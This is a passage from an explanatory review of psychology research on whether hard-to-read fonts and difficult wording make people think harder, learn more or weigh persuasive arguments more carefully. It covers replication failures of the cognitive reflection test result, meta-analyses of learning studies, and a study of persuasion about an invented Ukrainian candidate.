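About 70% of these people took part in a single online study, which is a fair reason to be wary of the bottom row, but the paper experiments show no effect on their own. Familiarity with the problems doesn't explain the result either. More than half of the online participants had seen at least one of the problems before, but Meyer and colleagues also found no effect among people who were new to all three. People did notice the difference between the fonts. In the online study, they rated the difficulty of the hard font 3.7 out of 5 and that of the easy one 1.8.

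The whole effect in the Princeton study came from the widgets problem, which 16 of the 20 students with the hard font solved, compared with 4 of the 20 with the easy one. On the bat-and-ball problem, the one people usually quote, the hard-font group did slightly worse. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved the widgets problem. Meyer and colleagues calculate that if the easy-font group had solved it at that rate, the original result would have had a p-value of .36.

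They conclude that the easy-font group was unusually weak by chance. That can't fully explain the difference, because the hard-font group's 80% is as far above 50% as the easy-font group's 20% is below it. But both groups could have deviated by chance in opposite directions. With 20 people in each group, that is easier to believe than a real effect that doesn't appear among thousands of other people.

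### Does it work for clever people?

Thompson and colleagues' finding about cognitive ability suggested a way to reconcile the results. Even if hard-to-read text makes people think longer, it can't help those who would get the problem wrong however long they thought about it. Alter and colleagues had tested students at elite universities, who may have been more likely to benefit from thinking longer.

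Meyer and colleagues looked for this pattern in several ways and didn't find it. Across four experiments with Yale undergraduates, the average score was 2.16 in the easy-to-read font and 2.09 in the hard-to-read one. Among more than 5,000 people who answered questions from a standard intelligence test, the hard-to-read font didn't help at any level of performance.

A separate analysis covered the 2,145 people who solved all three problems after a hint that the tempting answers were wrong. These people could do the maths, so anything that made them think again before the hint should have raised their scores. Before the hint, they averaged 2.46 out of three in the easy font and 2.45 in the hard one. They had room to improve by only about half a problem, but the hard font produced no improvement.

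Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, asked whether poor numeracy could be hiding the effect. They tested 310 people and found that the hard-to-read font gave no benefit on numerical problems, whatever the person's numeracy, or on verbal problems, which have a tempting wrong answer but need no maths. They then combined their data with the earlier experiments and estimated the effect at g = −0.01, where g is a standardised difference much like d. The combined data were about 150 times more likely if the font had no effect than if it helped.

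In their second experiment, they told people to pay attention to the verbal problems and reflect on them, and this instruction substantially increased the number people solved. People could therefore do better on these problems by thinking more, but the hard-to-read font didn't lead them to do so.

The syllogism result from Experiment 4 has a similar replication record. Meyer and colleagues count one success and four failures. Collins reports that Many Labs 2, a large collaborative project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, also found no effect. Researchers who forecast the project's results had put the chance of success at 42% in a survey and 32% in a betting market.

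The claim remains popular despite this evidence. Collins counted 1,442 citations of the original paper by November 2025, compared with 349 and 139 for the two main papers that failed to reproduce its result. He was prompted by a *Harvard Business Review* article recommending harder-to-read fonts in AI transcription tools, so that people would check the transcripts more closely. Collins traces this advice to Alter and colleagues' paper, which is poor support for it. A hard-to-read font might still conceivably help with proofreading, which is a different task from the CRT.

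### The dispute over accuracy

In 2013, Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley replied to Thompson's experiments. They argued that accuracy is the wrong measure of deeper thought, since people can think hard and still get the answer wrong. They also argued that the problems were too difficult for students outside elite universities.

Thompson, Ackerman and colleagues (2013), in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency in the monitoring*, agreed that accuracy is a poor measure because a quick intuition is sometimes right. For that reason, they had also measured how long people took and whether they changed their answers. On difficulty, they noted that participants had answered 61% and 71% of the syllogisms correctly in the two experiments most like Alter's, well above chance, and that one of their CRT samples had done about as well as the Princeton students.

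The results on thinking time are the best evidence that hard-to-read print has an effect. People took longer over hard-to-read problems in three of the four experiments that measured thinking time. Slow reading doesn't explain this, because when asked for a quick first answer, people were equally fast with both kinds of print. The difference appeared only when they went on to reconsider, and hard-to-read print didn't make them more likely to change their answers.

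The evidence also went against the third step of the alarm, in which people come to trust their first answer less. People rated their answers as equally likely to be right in both kinds of print. Alter and colleagues had found lower confidence with hard print, but they had asked separate groups, who either did a task that involved no reasoning or looked at the problems without solving them. People may expect to do worse with faint print but still feel just as sure of their answer once they have one.

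Thompson and colleagues suggest that hard print creates a vague unease, and that most people respond by finding reasons for the answer they already have. That would explain why they take longer but keep their answer and stay confident. This is a guess, and the extra time is small. In the four CRT experiments that recorded time, people typically took 53 seconds with the hard font and 50 with the easy one. Only the people with the highest intelligence scores took longer, and Meyer and colleagues say they don't know how to interpret that. One of their co-authors, Guevara Pinto, had also measured pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort, and found no difference between the fonts.

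The objection about accuracy has some merit, because people can think more deeply without answering any better, even though better answers would suggest deeper thought. But better answers were the evidence Alter and colleagues reported in Experiments 1 and 4, and that result mostly failed to replicate. The remaining evidence is that people took a few seconds longer, which they may have spent thinking.

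### How many animals did Moses take?

Some findings from other tasks have held up a little better, or at least failed less clearly. One concerns the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, even though they know the Ark was Noah's.

In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Song and Schwarz (2008) gave 32 undergraduates a misleading question in either an easy-to-read or a hard-to-read font. They warned all the students that some questions might be ill-formed and told them to answer "can't say" to those. The students also got an ordinary question, which asked what country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives.

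| Answer | Easy font | Hard font |
|---|---|---|
| "Two" animals (wrong) | 15 of 17 | 8 of 15 |
| "Can't say" about Moses (right) | 1 of 17 | 6 of 15 |
| "Switzerland" (right) | 15 of 17 | 8 of 15 |

The hard font helped students catch the trick but made them worse at the ordinary question. A second experiment, with 60 students and a question about Joshua being swallowed by a whale (it was Jonah), showed the same general pattern, though the drop in correct answers to the ordinary question ("Switzerland") wasn't significant.

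Song and Schwarz argue that paying more attention would not by itself make people miss the answer "Switzerland". In their account, hard-to-read print makes a question seem less familiar, so people distrust the first answer that comes to mind. This distrust helps them avoid wrong answers but can also lead them to reject right ones.

Across both questions, students in the first experiment averaged 0.94 correct answers out of two with the easy font and 0.93 with the hard one. In the second, they averaged 0.87 and 0.90. The hard font had made them more doubtful, but hardly any better at telling the trick question from the ordinary one. A reader who responded to a persuasive message in this way would be less inclined to accept its arguments, whether they were strong or weak.

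Even the finding that hard-to-read text makes people more doubtful may not be reliable. Meyer and colleagues asked the Moses question of 539 people waiting for Fourth of July fireworks in Boston. In the easy font 69% said "two", and in the hard font 66% did, which isn't a significant difference. But they didn't warn people about trick questions, so this wasn't an exact repeat. Perhaps hard print helps people who are already looking for mistakes, but the original experiments were small, so chance is also a serious possibility.

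### Football bets and a deadly disease

A similar problem affects a finding about sports betting. A bet on a favourite "against the spread" wins only if the team wins by more than a set number of points. Most people back the favourite, though such bets have historically won no more often than bets on the underdog. In an experiment, Simmons and Nelson (2006) found that a hard-to-read font made people less likely to back the favourite.

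Meyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 12,400 responses during the 2014 American football season. People backed the favourite 61.5% of the time in the easy font and 60.0% in the hard one (p = .073). The effect appeared only when people were asked whether to bet on the favourite, not when they chose between the two teams. The reason for the small shift is also unclear. Some of it seemed to go with slower responses, which fits the idea that people were reflecting more, but the figure would also have moved towards 50% if a few people had given up on the hard print and answered at random.

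The best case for a surviving effect comes from research on framing. In the classic problem, a disease is expected to kill 600 people, and participants choose between a programme with a certain outcome and a riskier one with the same average outcome. More people choose the certain option when the problem describes how many will be saved than when it describes how many will die, although the numbers are equivalent. The framing effect is the difference between the percentages of people who choose the certain option under the two descriptions.

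Korn, Ries and colleagues (2017), in *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample*, tested whether a hard font would shrink it. They used the disease problem in all three of their experiments:

| Experiment | People | Framing effect, easy font | Framing effect, hard font |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 158 | 25 points | 11 points |
| Online, with a warning about the font | 271 | 8 points | 28 points |
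| Online, preregistered, no warning | 732 | 32 points | 20 points |

In the first two experiments, the font made no reliable difference. The third used a larger sample and a plan published in advance, and the hard font reduced the framing effect by 12 points. This result was significant on the planned one-sided test (p = .044), but a two-sided test would have given p ≈ .09. The effect of the font was not significant when the data from all three experiments were pooled.

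Korn and colleagues suggest that the result of the second experiment was due to their warning that the font might be hard to read, which gave people an innocent explanation for the difficulty. This fits the alarm hypothesis, under which the effect occurs only if people mistake the source of the difficulty. An analysis that took the warning into account supported the idea (p = .018), but the researchers did it after seeing the results.

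The laboratory experiment makes this harder to accept. It had no warning and included three other framing problems. The framing effect was smaller in the hard font for one of them, another disease problem, but larger for the other two (29 points instead of 18 for a computer virus, and 53 instead of 19 for damaged paintings). None of these differences was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, so they may well be noise. If chance can produce differences this large, a 12-point drop in one experiment is weaker evidence.

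### Noise of the other kind

Hard-to-read text might help people concentrate even if it doesn't make them reason better. Ball, Threadgold and colleagues (2018), in *Can Intrinsic and Extrinsic Metacognitive Cues Shield Against Distraction in Problem Solving?*, gave 64 people word puzzles, such as finding the word that goes with "dress", "dial" and "flower" (it's "sun"). Participants did some puzzles in quiet and others while a recorded story played through headphones.

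In quiet, the font made no difference. With the story playing, people solved more puzzles in the hard font (p = .05). Ball and colleagues think that the difficulty made people engage more with the task and so shut out the speech. But the font's effect wasn't significantly larger with the story than without it (p = .091), so this evidence is only suggestive. They also cite earlier studies in which a hard font protected proofreading and memory for prose from background speech.

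If that is right, a hard-to-read font might help someone concentrate on a written argument while on a noisy train. But they could still accept everything the writer says without questioning it.

### What this means for persuasion

The claim that hard-to-read text persuades by making people think has relied heavily on the CRT result, which can no longer support it. People noticed that the print was hard to read and spent slightly longer on the problems, but their answers didn't improve. Difficulty therefore seems to increase effort without increasing scrutiny. Showing that a faint font makes readers weigh arguments more carefully would require direct evidence from persuasion experiments, preferably ones that vary argument strength.

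If Thompson and colleagues are right that people use the extra time to defend their first answer, a hard-to-read font could backfire. Readers of a counterattitudinal message, one that argues against what they already believe, start with an answer of their own and might use the extra time to find reasons to keep it. Nobody in these experiments read such a message, so this is only a possibility, but it is as consistent with the data as the hope that readers would use the time to reconsider.

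However, maths problems are an odd proxy for persuasion. To do better on the CRT, people have to notice a trap and then calculate the right answer. Weighing an argument is more gradual. A reader might notice one extra weakness in a weak argument, or think of one more reason to accept a strong one, and shift their opinion a little. The CRT experiments can't rule out that hard-to-read text has this smaller effect, even if it is too weak to make people reject the answer "10 cents".

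Evidence about fonts also reveals little about difficult wording. Someone deciphering pale italics only has to make out the words, whereas someone puzzling out "progressive oxidation of its suspension members" has to work out what the sentence means, which is at least closer to thinking about whether the bridge should close. Readers can also blame a bad font on the printer, while bad wording comes from the author. Font studies can't show whether these differences make hard wording a better prompt for scrutiny than a hard font, or just leave readers confused and annoyed with the writer.

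Based on the research available in 2015, Meyer and colleagues thought that hard-to-read fonts might help memory even though they don't help reasoning, presumably because people remember words better when they read them more slowly.

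## Whether hard-to-read text improves learning

The idea that a hard-to-read font could help memory draws on education research showing that students sometimes learn more when studying is harder. The psychologist Robert Bjork calls an obstacle a "desirable difficulty" if it slows learning at first but improves later memory. Many obstacles slow learning without improving memory, though, and a faint font might be one of them.

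### What makes a difficulty desirable

Spacing is a standard example. A student who studies a chapter on Monday and again on Thursday forgets part of it in between, so Thursday's session feels worse than a second reading on Monday would have. But the student has to recall the forgotten parts, as an exam requires. Self-testing works similarly, because trying to answer a question before looking up the answer is practice for the exam.

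Filling in gaps can help too. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) found that people remembered pairs of words better when they had to supply missing letters, as in "salt: p_pp_r", than when they saw both words in full. Supplying the letters probably made them think about what goes with salt.

Someone who reads "salt: pepper" in pale italics doesn't have to come up with either word. They only have to make out the letters, which they can do without thinking about salt and won't have to do again in an exam. *Disfluency Meets Cognitive Load in Multimedia Learning* (Eitel, Kühl and colleagues, 2014) draws much the same distinction between reading poor print and generating an answer.

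If a hard-to-read font helps learning, it probably does so indirectly. Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan (2011) argue that readers who find a text difficult take this as a sign that they haven't mastered it, so they study it more carefully. This is the alarm hypothesis applied to studying. They accept that difficulty has no value in itself, and that prompting the same careful study without it would presumably work even better.

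### Two opposite predictions

Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed, starts from the fact that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. It divides the demands on this limited capacity into three kinds, which the bridge leaflet can illustrate:

- **Intrinsic load** comes from the material itself, such as how rust weakens a cable.
- **Extraneous load** comes from poor presentation, such as jumbled capitals.
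- **Germane load** is effort that contributes to learning, such as working out which other bridges might have the same problem.

If the alarm hypothesis is right, a hard font should increase germane load and so raise test scores. Cognitive load theory seems to predict the opposite, because deciphering the font adds extraneous load and leaves less capacity for learning. Eitel and colleagues point out that the theory's founders never made this prediction explicitly. They also suggest that it could fail because deciphering letters may strain perception without using much of the capacity for thinking.

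### Aliens and bad photocopies

Diemand-Yauman and colleagues tested the idea first in a laboratory and then in a school. In the laboratory, 28 people had 90 seconds to memorise 21 facts about three invented alien species, such as their diet and eye colour. Some saw the facts in 16-point black Arial and others in smaller, harder-to-read type. About 15 minutes later, everyone answered questions on seven of the facts.

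After excluding one outlier, the researchers found that people with the hard type answered 86.5% of the questions correctly and the others 72.8% (p < .05), a difference of about one correct answer in seven. Everyone had the same 90 seconds, so the hard-type group can't have done better just by studying for longer.

The school study involved 222 students at a public high school in Ohio. The researchers took the teachers' own worksheets and slides and put some of them in hard-to-read fonts. When they had no electronic copy, they moved the paper up and down while photocopying it. One teacher refused to use the font Haettenschweiler because he thought it was too hard to read, so his class got italic Comic Sans instead. The teachers knew that the study was about fonts but didn't know what result the researchers expected.

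After units lasting from a week and a half to nearly a month, the students took their normal tests. Those with the hard-to-read materials scored higher (d = 0.45, p < .001), and a survey found no sign that they liked the subject less or felt more confused. Here are the results by course, in standard deviations from the course average:

| Course | Normal materials | Hard-to-read materials | Difference |
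|---|---|---|---|
| Regular physics | −1.13 | 0.42 | 1.55 |
| Honors physics | −0.25 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Honors English | −0.18 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| History | −0.18 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Advanced Placement English | −0.06 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Chemistry | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

Regular physics stands out. Without it, the average of the remaining differences is about 0.24.

A bigger problem is that the researchers assigned whole class sections to the fonts, but their statistical test treated the 222 students as if each had been assigned separately. Students in the same section share lessons, classmates and a timetable, so one section can easily do better than another for reasons unrelated to fonts. If there were only about a dozen sections, a couple of strong ones could have ended up with the hard-to-read fonts by chance. The researchers don't report the sections' scores from before the study, which would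 have helped to rule this out. So the classroom result is much less certain than p < .001 suggests.

### What happened when others tried it

Raising exam results simply by changing the font would be very useful, and dozens of follow-up studies appeared. Some found a benefit, while others found harm. French and colleagues (2013) gave 275 pupils a text about a fictional star. About 35 minutes later, those who had read it in the decorative font Monotype Corsiva recalled more facts than those who had read it in Arial. But Miele and Molden (2010) found that people remembered less of a passage about television news when it was in a hard-to-read italic font.

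Most studies found no difference in learning between hard-to-read and easy-to-read text. *Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes* (Xie, Zhou and Liu, 2018) lists three groups of researchers who reused the original study's material about aliens and found no benefit. One group, Rummer and colleagues, ran three experiments with a total of 201 people, compared with 27 in the original analysis.

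The first of Eitel and colleagues' four experiments produced a positive result that proved misleading. In it, 84 students studied an explanation of how a toilet flushes, with text that was either clear or looked like a bad photocopy. Students with the bad copy did no better at describing the process, but they did better on questions that required them to apply it, such as why water might keep running into the tank (11.8 points against 10.1, p = .02). They also reported more mental effort. Together, these results seemed to be good evidence that the harder text led to deeper processing.

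The second experiment, with 85 students, found no benefit. These students had been given three minutes instead of one with an introductory page, and the researchers wondered whether the extra time had made the hard text seem less worth the trouble. They compared the short and long introductions in a third experiment, and the hard text didn't help with either. A fourth experiment, using a text about lightning, also found no benefit. Using Bayesian analysis of the data from all 308 students, the researchers estimated a 93% or 94% probability, depending on the test, that the font had no effect.

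They also found that students who reported more effort didn't score higher, and that those who found the material more difficult scored lower. Weaker students would naturally find the material harder, so the second finding doesn't show that feeling difficulty hurts learning.

Xie and colleagues combined 25 articles, with 3,135 participants, on learning from written or spoken texts. Some of the studies used poor audio or a halting speaker instead of a hard-to-read font.

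| Outcome | Effect of perceptual disfluency (d) |
|---|---|
| Recall of the material | −0.01 |
| Applying it to new problems | 0.03 |
| Learners' predictions of their own scores | −0.43 |
| Study time | 0.52 |

The last two rows fit the first part of the alarm hypothesis quite well. Learners with the hard version expected to do worse, and when they could choose how long to study, they generally took longer. But they remembered no more. The extra time may have gone into deciphering the text, or learners may have studied more carefully but the extra load cancelled out the benefit; an average effect of zero is consistent with both.

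Other researchers later checked the meta-analysis by Xie and colleagues and found errors in the recall data, including two results recorded in the wrong direction. Correcting one would favour hard print and correcting the other would favour easy print, so the average may not change much. Still, the estimate of −0.01 is less precise than it looks. The result for applying the material held up better.

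Later experiments haven't strengthened the case for hard-to-read fonts. In *The effect of signaling in dependence on the extraneous cognitive load* (Beege, Nebel and colleagues, 2020), 138 university students read about tsunamis in either Arial or Mistral, a script font that ranked last of 22 for readability in a pretest. Mistral increased effort and frustration but did not affect learning.

### A font designed to be memorable

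One possible explanation for these failures is that researchers picked the wrong fonts. A team at RMIT University in Australia designed a font, Sans Forgetica, to produce the right amount of difficulty. Its letters slant backwards and have pieces missing, so readers have to fill in the gaps. This makes reading it a little more like completing "p_pp_r", although the reader is completing the shape of a letter rather than coming up with a word.

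In *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font*, Cui and Liu (2022) showed 66 undergraduates lists of words in Arial or Sans Forgetica, each word for one second. The students then had to pick out, from a longer list, the words they had seen. They recognised 78% of the Sans Forgetica words and 75% of the Arial ones (p = .048).

A student can raise this score by saying "yes, I saw that one" more often, so Cui and Liu also calculated a measure that takes false alarms into account. The fonts didn't differ on that measure (p = .48). The students seem to have been slightly more willing to say yes to words in Sans Forgetica. In a second experiment, students scored better on the stricter measure when the test words were in Sans Forgetica, but Cui and Liu still doubt that the font helps much.

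They also summarise earlier research on the font, which found mixed results for single words and word pairs but consistently found no benefit for remembering or understanding longer texts. One of these studies, by Cushing and Bodner, found that Sans Forgetica made proofreaders worse at spotting typos and no better at spotting errors of grammar or word choice. This is relevant to the advice to put AI transcripts in a harder font.

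### Remembering words that weren't there

Most of these studies counted what people remembered correctly. Sanchez and Naylor (2018), in *Disfluent presentations lead to the creation of more false memories*, also counted how often people remembered words they hadn't been shown. They gave 51 students six lists of related words. One list included "nurse", "hospital" and "stethoscope" but left out "doctor", which people often remember seeing anyway.

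Students who read the lists in Mistral recalled about as many of the words on them as those who read them in Arial. But they falsely recalled an average of 1.69 of the six missing words, compared with 0.84 for the Arial group (p = .004). In a later recognition test, they were also more confident that they had seen the missing words.

One possible explanation is that people who concentrate on "nurse" and "hospital" also activate related ideas, such as "doctor". If so, the hard font made people process the words more deeply, which led to errors. Sanchez and Naylor didn't test this explanation, and their study was small and used lists designed to cause false memories. Still, it shows that counting only correct answers can miss an increase in false memories.

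### Less motivated readers

A newer experiment used a longer text and a harder-to-read font. Tietz, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Demotivated, but still attentive*, had 151 people, nearly all students, read a 2,780-word scientific article about evolution, shown one sentence at a time in one of three fonts. They were interrupted 14 times with questions about whether their mind was wandering and how motivated they were. Afterward, they took an 18-question comprehension test.

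| Measure | Black Arial | Grey italic Comic Sans | Grey italic Edwardian Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt difficulty from the presentation (1–6) | 2.69 | 3.45 | 5.75 |
| Mind wandering when asked | 33% | 35% | 37% |
| Questions answered correctly | 56% | 52% | 50% |
| Motivation while reading (1–6) | 4.32 | 3.90 | 3.57 |

Neither mind wandering nor comprehension differed significantly between the fonts. For comprehension, the data were about seven times more likely if the font had no effect than if it had one. Comprehension scores tended to fall as the font got harder to read, so a small reduction in comprehension is more plausible than a small improvement.

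Motivation clearly fell. Tietz and colleagues attribute this to the strongly disfluent font, but most of the drop in the ratings people gave afterwards had already appeared with Comic Sans. Average interest was 3.94 with Arial, 3.20 with Comic Sans and 3.15 with Edwardian Script, and ratings of how worthwhile the reading was followed the same pattern.

This casts some doubt on the idea that hard text persuades by prompting scrutiny, which requires difficulty to raise motivation. These readers had no personal stake in the article, and someone reading about their own pension might keep going even if the text were hard. But easily bored readers are the ones who would need difficulty to motivate them.

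### Perhaps it works under the right conditions

Hard-to-read text could help some people, or help with some materials, even if its average effect is zero. Researchers have proposed many conditions under which it might help. A condition they noticed after collecting the data is weaker evidence than one they predicted, because a small study with several groups and tests will often contain a difference somewhere by chance. For example, Eitel and colleagues' guess about the introductory page was a sensible explanation of an unexpected result, but it failed as soon as they tested it.

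Xie and colleagues examined 13 conditions that might change how hard-to-read text affects recall, including prior knowledge, study time, the medium and whether people expected a test. They found that none did, although 13 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have had about a 49% chance of producing at least one false positive. But they could only compare whole studies, which is an imprecise way to look for such conditions, and the later check of their meta-analysis found that they had put some studies in the wrong categories.

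Diemand-Yauman and colleagues suggested that a font could be too easy to trigger careful study or so hard that it prevents learning. Seufert and colleagues (2017) found that moderate difficulty helped while extreme difficulty hurt. But this idea can explain almost any failure to find a benefit. For example, when an earlier study found no memory benefit from smaller type, Diemand-Yauman and colleagues suggested that the smaller type, at 18 points, was still too easy to read.

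To test the idea properly, researchers have to say in advance which fonts count as mild, as Tietz and colleagues did. Faber and colleagues (2017) had found that grey Comic Sans reduced mind wandering, though it didn't improve comprehension. Tietz and colleagues therefore predicted that Comic Sans would help people focus and Edwardian Script would distract them, but neither font had the predicted effect.

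People who expect a test may study carefully whatever the font, so a hard-to-read font would add little. According to Cui and Liu, Geller and Peterson found a benefit for Sans Forgetica, a hard-to-read font, only when people didn't expect a test. *Testing Expectancy, but not Judgements of Learning, Moderate the Disfluency Effect* (2018) also reports that expecting a test changed the effect of hard-to-read words.

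Hard-to-read text may improve learning only when readers don't expect a test. This is one of the more plausible conditions, but it can't explain the original classroom result, because those students knew they would have exams. It would also make hard fonts useless for most studying. It could matter more for persuasion, because people don't expect to be tested on a leaflet.

**The type of test.** Eitel and colleagues found one benefit, which was in applying the material, not recalling it. Other researchers have found the reverse, and some argue that hard-to-read text helps only when the test uses the same kind of processing as the studying. For example, paying close attention to a word's letters might help someone recognise the word later but not understand a passage any better. The Sans Forgetica results loosely fit this explanation, though even the benefit for single words is doubtful.

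The benefit of a desirable difficulty should appear later, but most of these experiments tested people within the hour. Xie and colleagues compared delays of up to ten minutes with anything longer, so we can learn little from their comparison about remembering something for an exam. Weissgerber and Reinhard (2017) found no benefit from a hard-to-read font straight after studying but a clear one two weeks later, as we would expect from a desirable difficulty. This is only one experiment, but it is a better reason for further research than most of the others.

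Hard-to-read fonts may help only able readers, who have enough spare capacity to benefit from the extra effort. One study found that the font Sans Forgetica helped good spellers learn new words but not poor spellers. Lehmann and colleagues (2016) found that a hard-to-read font helped only people with a large working memory, the capacity to hold and use information over short periods, but Weissgerber and colleagues (2023) couldn't reproduce this. The claim that such fonts help only clever people solve maths problems also failed to replicate.

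### Simple material in hard print

The strongest recent evidence that the effect of hard-to-read text depends on a condition comes from Beege, Mengelkamp and Nebel (2026), in *Challenging the notion of a general disfluency effect*. They predicted that hard-to-read text would help with simple material, which leaves people with spare mental capacity, and hurt with complex material, which doesn't. Complex material had high "element interactivity", meaning that people have to consider many pieces of information together to understand any of them. They based the prediction on their earlier experiments, which used a different topic for each level of complexity. This time they varied the complexity within each topic.

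In the first experiment, 76 students read a biology text written in either short, simple sentences or long ones with several subordinate clauses. In the second, 74 students studied a genetics diagram with its ideas either grouped into a few boxes or spread over many. The researchers made the hard-to-read print by repeatedly printing and scanning the material until it degraded.

| Material | Recall, easy print | Recall, hard print | Extra study time with hard print |
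|---|---|---|---|
| Text, simple | 28.4 | 34.2 | 27% |
| Text, complex | 27.9 | 27.2 | 16% |
| Diagram, simple | 29.1 | 38.3 | 48% |
| Diagram, complex | 29.7 | 27.2 | 29% |

The maximum recall score was 51 for the text and 43 for the diagram. In both experiments, hard-to-read print improved recall of the simple material (p = .043 and .045), and the effect of print depended significantly on the material's complexity. Because this pattern was predicted and appeared twice, it is stronger evidence than a pattern found once by searching the data.

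There are several reasons for caution. Each group had only about 19 people, and both p-values are close to the significance threshold. The predicted harm to learning complex material didn't appear, and hard print didn't significantly improve students' ability to apply either kind of simple material. Students also didn't rate the complex diagram as more complex than the simple one, so it isn't clear that the second experiment varied complexity as intended.

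Study time is another problem, because students could take as long as they liked and recall improved most where hard print added the most time. Extra time can't be the whole explanation, since it didn't help with the complex material. But when the researchers adjusted scores for study time, hard print made learning less efficient in three of four comparisons. A student with limited time might therefore do better to read two clear pages than one that is hard to read.

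The results also don't support the usual explanation, which is that hard print helps by giving students a more realistic sense of what they haven't yet learned. Beege and colleagues expected hard print to make students judge their own learning more accurately, but it made their judgments less accurate, mostly with simple material. If hard print does help, it may be for some other reason.

### When the content is difficult

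Tietz and colleagues describe a standard three-level model of reading, in which readers first recognise the words, then combine them into statements, and finally connect those statements to what they already know. A hard-to-read font interferes with the first level, which takes practised readers little attention, while complicated wording interferes with the second and third.

Hard-to-read fonts and difficult wording don't have the same effects. Most studies have found that people's minds wander more when a text has longer words or sentences, but Tietz and colleagues found no such effect for fonts. Difficult wording also made learning worse in Beege and colleagues' first experiment. Students who read simple sentences scored about 14.6 out of 24 on applying the material, compared with 11.6 for those who read the same content in complicated sentences (p = .005).

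But one kind of difficulty in the content can help some readers. It concerns cohesion, meaning how explicitly a text connects its ideas. Here are two versions of the leaflet:

> The city should close the bridge because its cables are rusting, and rusty cables can snap.

> The city should close the bridge. Its cables are rusting.

The second version is shorter and has no hard words, but readers have to work out why rust matters. This is easy for someone who knows about bridges, but others may be left with two unconnected facts.

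McNamara and colleagues (1996) tested this with school students and biology texts. Students who knew little about the topic learned more from the cohesive version. Those who already knew a fair amount did better with the less cohesive version on questions that required deeper understanding, apparently because the gaps in the text made them use their own knowledge. They had no such advantage in remembering what the text said.

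This resembles filling in "p_pp_r" much more than reading pale italics does, because readers have to supply part of the meaning, and it works only if they can. Replacing "rusting" with "progressive oxidation" creates a different problem, since a reader who works out the phrase learns only what the plain word would have told them.

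## How difficult wording changes the weighing of arguments

A difficult phrase like "progressive oxidation" could change how readers judge an argument for closing a bridge. It might slow them down and make them examine the reasoning more closely, or they might lose patience with the vocabulary before they reach the reasoning.

Few researchers have varied argument strength or source status along with the wording. Most of their findings suggest that difficult wording makes people weigh arguments less well.

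### Motivation and ability

Suppose the leaflet gave a poor reason for closing the bridge:

> The city should close the bridge because a bridge in another country fell down.

Most readers would quickly notice that this says little about the local bridge. Here is the same reason in harder words:

> Municipal authorities should discontinue operation of the bridge, consequent upon the structural failure of a crossing situated in a foreign jurisdiction.

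A weak argument is just as weak when it is worded in a difficult way, but the wording reduces readers' *ability* to scrutinise it because they must first work out what it claims.

Difficult wording might also increase readers' *motivation* to weigh an argument. Readers who aren't sure they have understood a leaflet may read it again. By the third reading, they might know its argument better than someone who skimmed a plainly worded version, and reject it more firmly.

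The effects on ability and motivation needn't cancel out. Anyone who finds the words hard loses some ability to weigh the arguments, but motivation rises only in people who respond to difficulty by trying harder. Some people try less, like the students whose motivation fell when they read about evolution in a hard-to-read font. Extra motivation also helps only if people can act on it. They can reread a sentence in a leaflet but not in a speech, and rereading won't help someone who doesn't know what a word means.

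### Why more scrutiny doesn't mean more persuasion

A simple model shows what is at stake for the writer. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers:

*attitude = p × Q + (1 − p) × C*

Here *p* is the share of weight that a reader gives to the arguments, *Q* is the strength of the arguments, and *C* is the pull of cues such as the writer's status. A positive attitude means agreement. Let Q be +2 for strong arguments and −2 for weak ones, and let C be +1, because the writer seems fairly respectable. If readers of plain text give the arguments 40% of the weight, their attitudes are:

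*Strong arguments: 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4*

*Weak arguments: 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 1 = −0.2*

Hard wording could move *p* in either direction:

| | p | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 0.4 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| Hard wording, more scrutiny | 0.7 | 1.7 | −1.1 | 2.8 |
| Hard wording, less scrutiny | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If difficult wording makes readers scrutinize arguments more closely, strong arguments become more persuasive and weak ones less so. If it makes readers scrutinize them less, strong arguments lose a little persuasiveness, while weak ones gain enough to turn mild disagreement into mild agreement.

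Closer scrutiny can make even a good case less persuasive if the cue is more favorable than the arguments. If a Nobel laureate signs the leaflet and the cue's value, C, is +3, strong arguments (Q = +2) produce an attitude of 2.6 when their weight, *p*, is 0.4, but only 2.3 when it is 0.7. Giving the arguments more weight raises agreement only when Q is greater than C.

When *p* falls, the status of the source should also matter more. But the model's weights add up to one, so the cues must gain whatever influence the arguments lose, while real readers might discount both. The model also leaves out that difficult wording can change Q, if people misread an argument, or C, if they think less of the writer, as Oppenheimer's readers did.

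### A candidate for president of Ukraine

Carpenter (2010), in *A Spinozan Model of Persuasion*, ran the argument-strength test with easy and hard wording. The 360 undergraduates read about an invented candidate for president of Ukraine, so they had no earlier opinion of him. The message covered his policies on Russia, energy, corruption, the economy and AIDS. In the strong versions, the policies had sensible reasons and support from qualified experts. In the weak versions, the logic was faulty and the support came from sources such as the candidate's own party.

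One weak argument supported raising taxes on small businesses. The easy version was "When businesses pay more taxes, they work harder to make money." The hard version was "When businesses are faced with increased taxation, they work increasingly rigorously to sustain profitability." Both claims are doubtful, but readers need longer to notice this in the hard version.

On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text, the easy versions scored 53 and 61, while the hard ones scored 10 and 16. Students also rated the hard versions as more difficult, at 4.14 out of 7 compared with 3.07 for the easy ones.

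Carpenter told a third of the students to evaluate the arguments and a third to memorise the message, and gave the rest no special instructions. Carpenter and Frank Boster published the results for this last group of 120 as a separate paper in 2013. These are the average attitudes towards the candidate, on a seven-point scale:

| Instructions | Wording | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
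| None | Easy | 5.52 | 3.56 | 1.96 |
| None | Hard | 4.74 | 4.37 | 0.37 |
| Evaluate | Easy | 5.02 | 3.41 | 1.61 |
| Evaluate | Hard | 5.07 | 3.87 | 1.20 |
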